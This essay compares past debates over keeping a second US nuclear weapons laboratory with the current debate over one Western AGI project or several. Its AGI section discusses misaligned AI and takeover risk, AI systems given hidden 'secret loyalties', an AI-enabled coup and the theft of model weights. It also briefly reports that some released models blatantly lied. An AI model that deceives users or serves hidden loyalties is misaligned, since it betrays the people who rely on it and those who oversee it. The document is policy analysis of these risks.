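In the same article, Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, said he would ask people at Los Alamos what was wrong with Livermore's giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, and people at Livermore what was wrong with a large Los Alamos test facility. This informal check gives people outside the government information that no formal procedure provides. It also depends on some of the antagonism that the yearly assessment is meant to keep out, so a reform that made the laboratories friendlier could leave outsiders knowing less.

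### The Galvin task force

The first serious attempt to end Livermore's weapons role came in February 1995, while this system was still taking shape. A task force appointed by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and led by Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, proposed that Livermore hand over its weapons work to Los Alamos within about five years. In its chapter on national security, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online, the task force argued that the laboratories overlapped most in weapons design and that Livermore looked after only four of the eleven designs in the stockpile. Livermore would keep enough designers to work on proliferation and intelligence, and to review Los Alamos's work for several years while the government arranged another form of review. The task force thought there were many ways to get independent review, and that the need for it did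 not by itself justify two design laboratories.

O'Leary was at first "favorably disposed" to the idea. By September she had changed her mind, according to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*. She had found that the move would save just under $50 million a year, which she did not think was worth a risk to the stockpile. The saving was little more than one per cent of the $4 billion the administration wanted for maintaining the weapons that year, presumably because most of Livermore's work would have moved to New Mexico rather than stopped. Galvin called the outcome "a judgment call", but Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, complained that O'Leary had let her department evaluate its own programmes.

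Politics probably mattered as well. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, announced that all three weapons laboratories would stay. He also said he had been able to seek a test ban because their directors had assured him that they could maintain the weapons without tests. He had announced the ban only six weeks earlier, and closing one director's weapons programme so soon afterwards would have been awkward. O'Leary called keeping the laboratories "the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing", which could refer to technical confidence in the weapons or to the laboratories' support for the ban. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organisation, takes the harsher view that peer review between Los Alamos and Livermore mainly protects their programmes and funding.

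Galvin's group was right that independent review does not have to come from a second laboratory, as the British reviewer at Sandia showed, but the alternatives may not go deep enough. US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, already has a panel of retired designers and officers who review them every year. The National Academies committee thought the panel valuable but said its reviews lack the technical depth of true peer review. Reviewers need current design skills and their own codes to reach that depth, and an organisation with both would closely resemble Livermore.

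### The Overskei task force

Ten years later Congress asked again, and this time a House committee wanted outside experts, because insiders had always recommended keeping every site open. David Overskei, who ran a consulting firm, chaired the task force that published the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Recommendations for the Nuclear Weapons Complex of the Future* (2005).

The task force found that the three laboratories used about two-thirds of the nuclear weapons budget. It said they routinely competed and set their own requirements to justify new facilities and duplicate research, "in the fear that one laboratory may become superior". Critics had complained for decades that the laboratories created demand for new weapons, and now they seemed to be creating demand for buildings and equipment too. Greg Mello (2014) of the Los Alamos Study Group later called the result "entrepreneurial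 mission inflation".

Security was the other large cost. Six of the eight sites in the weapons complex held significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, most of the sites now had homes or businesses next door, and guarding them took nearly 15 per cent of the budget. The task force wanted to move this material to a single new production centre and close redundant facilities. It thought all three laboratories were needed for the moment and did not recommend closing any of them, but it thought the long-term need for two physics laboratories would depend on how the complex performed. Washington Monthly reported that some members privately wanted to go further, which would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore, the smaller of the two.

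The task force estimated that its whole plan would cost an extra $10 billion by 2015 and then save $25 billion by 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* pointed out that these figures rested on optimistic assumptions, that the plan would abandon buildings the country had already paid for, and that political opposition to closing sites might block it. Both laboratories stayed open, and in 2015 the National Academies committee, whose members included Overskei, recommended that they keep independent design capabilities.

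### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The Overskei task force complained about rivalry between the laboratories, but it wanted them to start competing immediately to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. This weapon was intended to be easier to build and maintain than existing ones, unusable if stolen, and dependable without a nuclear test. The first version would replace the W76 on the Navy's Trident missiles. Congress had begun the programme by adding $9 million, which the administration had not requested, to the 2005 budget.

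Each laboratory had a core team of about twenty, with a few hundred others working part-time, and in March 2006 each submitted a proposal of more than 1,000 pages. Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, said he had to tell people to go home at night. He and Bruce Goodwin, his counterpart at Livermore, each told the Los Angeles Times that his own laboratory's design was better (*Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*). The Nuclear Weapons Council had hoped to choose in November but did not. Linton Brooks, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, told Kestenbaum (2006) that this was because "we have two really good designs". In March 2007 the government chose Livermore's design.

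During the contest each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs, but it also left resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that the National Academies committee still found in 2015. The committee blamed the procedure, which gave the teams no chance to answer each other as scientists before the officials heard the criticism. The same laboratories examine each other's weapons in the yearly assessment without this resentment, most likely because neither stands to lose a contract.

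Congress then stopped funding the programme, which received nothing in fiscal years 2008 and 2009 although the NNSA had asked for $88.8 million for 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. The Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009. Nobody had built a prototype, so the designers never learned whether the winning warhead was practical to manufacture.

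The contest gave each laboratory a strong reason to look for faults in the other's warhead, but neither had much reason to say that the country could manage without a new one. Outsiders made that argument, including Richard Garwin, who had helped design the Mike device, and Sidney Drell, a physicist who had long advised the Energy Department. The laboratories had predicted that the plutonium cores of existing warheads would last 45 to 60 years. In November 2006, while the council was still deliberating, a new study raised the estimate to 85 to 100 years or more, which made a new warhead much less urgent.

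### Competition gives way to a division of labour

The laboratories held more than fifty design competitions during the Cold War, according to Physics Today's *academies urge new weapons designs*. Since 1992 they had held none that went as far as a prototype. The National Academies committee therefore judged design competition to be in poor shape, though it found peer review healthy. It expected the last people with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons to be gone within a decade or so. To train designers, it proposed regular contests in which the laboratories would build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. That purpose differs from the Air Force's reasons for wanting a second laboratory in 1952.

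In the meantime the government has tended to divide the work. In 2001 it assigned Livermore to refurbish the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed, and Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work. By 2023 Livermore was responsible for three of the seven weapon types in the stockpile and was leading work on the W87-1, which is due to replace the W78, a warhead Los Alamos is responsible for. Bartman notes that Livermore depends on Los Alamos for the W87-1's plutonium cores and detonators. This saves money by avoiding duplicate factories, but a long stoppage at Los Alamos would delay Livermore's warhead too.

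### Spies

A second laboratory also gives spies a second place to look for the same kind of secrets. Utt (1999) wrote in *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* that China might have illegally acquired nuclear weapons and radar technology from several of the department's laboratories. Clinton said in *Statement Announcing a Review of Security at the Department of Energy* that the department's counterintelligence budget had risen from $2 million to $31 million since 1995.

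Neither statement shows how much of the risk came from having two design laboratories. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union from wartime Los Alamos, when it was the only one. The larger risk may now come from peer review, because reviewers need the other laboratory's data, and a spy on a review team at either laboratory could learn a good deal about the weapons of both.

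## The debate over one AGI project or several

In 1952 the United States added a second nuclear weapons laboratory. To get a single AGI project today, the government would instead have to reduce the number of projects, by merging the existing companies or closing all but the leader.

### Proposals for a national project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being nationalised outright.

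Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option, partly because he doubts that a private company could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. He also expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and thinks a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the armed forces. He points out that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear weapons by giving companies arsenals of their own.

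In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive could carry out such a coup without the help of the laboratory's staff, because AI would by then do most of their work. But his argument about command does not account for an army that relied on AI to the same degree. It would also have fewer people in a position to refuse an illegal order, so the safeguard he trusts in government could weaken at the same time.

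The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea in the annual report it sent to Congress on 19 November 2024, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The report's top recommendation, as quoted by the news site MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), points out that the money would go to "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies" under multiyear contracts. Despite its name, the program would therefore pay existing rivals to go faster and would not have to merge them into one laboratory.

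The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare", but the political climate favoured the proposal. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and reported a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that China would respond if the United States set out to build a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the effort. Their argument counts more against an open American bid for dominance than against having one project. A government that paid five companies to race could provoke the same response, although one large site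 would be an easier target.

### Davidson and Hadshar's case against centralising

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reviewed the arguments on both sides in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They think it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They define a single project as one in which only one organisation does pre-training, the costly first stage of building a model. Under this definition, a country would still have several projects if a regulator decided which companies could train what.

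A merger would relieve Western companies of the pressure to neglect safety to stay ahead of each other. Davidson and Hadshar expect this gain to be smaller than it looks, because the government could regulate the companies instead, and because rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous without losing it. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. Davidson and Hadshar assume that beating China would be the motive, and the commission's recommendation supports that assumption.

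Davidson and Hadshar worry mainly about the power a single project would have. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best models, so it could keep them for its own use, whereas companies with competitors share access because they need the revenue. Rules could require the project to share access, but Davidson and Hadshar question whether such a powerful organisation would follow them. The project's leaders could also more easily give an AI system hidden biases towards the interests of its developers or some small group, which Davidson and Hadshar call secret loyalties. They concede that fierce competition might also help a chief executive justify skipping the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

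Aschenbrenner and these two critics disagree partly because he compares a government project with an unaccountable company, while they compare it with several regulated companies. The critics' comparison seems fairer as long as no company gets far ahead of the others. If one does, they suggest that the government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also make it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

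They also deny that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and each cover its costs. This argument is a little optimistic, since two competitors would probably charge less than a monopolist and have less revenue to split.

Some proposals fall between one project and several. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a central project that does only pre-training and safety tests, then shares its models with companies that adapt and sell them. One of their readers preferred a coalition that would develop several AGIs in coordination, an idea the reader credited to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Each member would use its own computers, but all would train their models at the same time. This would keep several centres of power without a race between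 them, provided the members trusted each other not to train ahead of the others.

### Whether one bad system is enough

Davidson and Hadshar also published their analysis on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter raised an argument they had left out. The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what people intend, and others are misaligned. If destroying humanity is easier than defending it, an aligned system drawn three months earlier will not help much against a misaligned one, so the best policy is to draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully. The argument applies even if the projects are not racing each other. If each project carried an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster, the risk of at least one disaster would be about 14 per cent with three projects and about 26 per cent with six.

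Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She worried more about a misaligned system with no equal than about one that had to contend with powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that one responsible laboratory could rescue the rest by finding and sharing a method of alignment, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power, or showing that safe practices can be profitable. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

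The two sides could agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose five projects each have an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success protects everybody, and much worse if a single failure is fatal.

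Davidson thought that a single success would matter more then and for the next few years, but accepted that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The commenter doubted that a company would share a valuable method with its competitors, and had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year.

They returned to the subject in 2025. By then several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including the commenter, used them anyway because they were more capable. Both took this as modest evidence against relying on consumers to reward safety. Davidson doubted that a typical government project would do much better, but other conversations had made him more worried about racing. Judging by the thread, he wrote in the same reply that two projects are probably better than one, and probably better than six.

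That position is more precise than the original analysis, and it has some logic. If each project has a 40 per cent chance of success, a second raises the chance of at least one success from 40 to 64 per cent, while a sixth raises it only from 92 to 95. By contrast, if each project carries a small risk of disaster, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar fear a monopoly most, and a second project ends it. But the probabilities are guesses, so none of this shows that two is the right number. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. They accept that their best guess would be wrong if the danger of AI takeover outweighed that of concentrated power, but they doubt that it does. In the discussion, one of them added that even someone who thought a takeover much more likely could not be sure that centralisation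 was good, partly because it might worsen the race with China.

### The arithmetic of theft

A comment in the same discussion applies similar reasoning to spies, starting from two figures the commenter made up for illustration. Suppose spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects, they would have to divide their effort, so suppose their chance falls to 33 per cent at each. The chance that at least one project loses its weights is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. To keep that chance at 50 per cent, two projects would each have to reduce their risk to about 29 per cent, and three to about 21 per cent.

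Multiplying the chances like this assumes that break-ins at different projects are independent. They probably are not, because AI companies use much of the same hardware and software, and a trick that works on one will often work on another. In the extreme case, where thieves get into all three projects or none, the combined risk is only 33 per cent, which is lower than for the single project. With these inputs the true figure probably lies between 33 and 70 per cent, so the example does not show which arrangement is safer. It also treats all three projects' models as equally worth stealing, but if one company were well ahead, its security would matter far more than the others'.

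The 50 per cent for a single project is also questionable. Davidson and Hadshar think that a merger would improve security but also attract more determined attacks, because China would infer that the United States considered AGI decisive. A critic objected that the incentive to steal a model depends on what the model can do, not on who built it. That seems right for most thieves. China's inference could still matter, though less if its leaders had already reached the same view of AGI. A merged project could also have more employees, and therefore more potential spies, than the companies it replaced. In one of Davidson and Hadshar's examples, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000.

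One of the two also argued that security only has to be good enough, even if a single project's would be better. This author expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5, the top two levels on a five-level scale. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. If that is right, there is little security case for merging the projects. But the author gave no evidence for this expectation, and the published analysis says that its authors are not security experts.

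### The Manhattan Project as the usual example

The usual nuclear example in this debate is the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner, Davidson and Hadshar do not mention Livermore, and neither do the LessWrong commenters. Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project to show how a government that ignores a new technology can change its mind. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

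In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that centralisation would probably slow AI progress a great deal, a view that another participant credits to the researcher John Wentworth. Someone then asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme. The reply was that the Manhattan Project clearly sped things up, but only because almost no Western group had been working on a bomb before it, so the project started work rather than merging rivals. This overstates how little came before, since Fermi already had his small grant and British scientists were studying the bomb. The main point still holds. AGI already has several well-funded projects, so the success of the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of what would happen if the government merged them.

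The same reply offered fusion energy as a better example. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Others in the thread blamed the lack of good magnets and electronics, and suggested that the field had centralised because fusion was hard. As in the dispute over the Super, Los Alamos's failed hydrogen bomb concept, it is difficult to separate the effect of having one dominant programme from the difficulty of the problem.

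One author of the analysis conceded that people who want more time to work on alignment could count slower progress as a significant advantage of centralisation, but did not favour bureaucracy that slows everything down and makes people less competent. Another participant noted that a single project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree.

### Rival companies under informal federal control

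In December 2026 the American companies were still competing, but the government had gained considerable power over them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how this happened. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to thirty days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

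Aschenbrenner was right that the government would get involved, and the dates he gave for a national project have not passed. So far, though, events fit Davidson and Hadshar's view that a government can control AI companies without merging them. They had hoped for well-designed regulation, and the current arrangement is at best a rough version of it. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Having several companies has therefore not kept the government's dealings with them open to the public.

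On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Competition evidently does not rule out restraint, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The most likely reasons are that other companies carried on and that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. A single Western project that stopped for six weeks would probably postpone those capabilities by much longer, though its leaders would have to be willing to stop.

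Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. So two fierce competitors can cooperate on secrecy when publication would be dangerous. The duplication gave each company some assurance that its finding was real, but it also meant that thieves could steal the finding from either company. And it suggests that such secrets may not last, because if one company had kept quiet, the other would have found the weaknesses anyway. A single American project would have kept the discovery in one place, but it could not have stopped a foreign laboratory from making it too.
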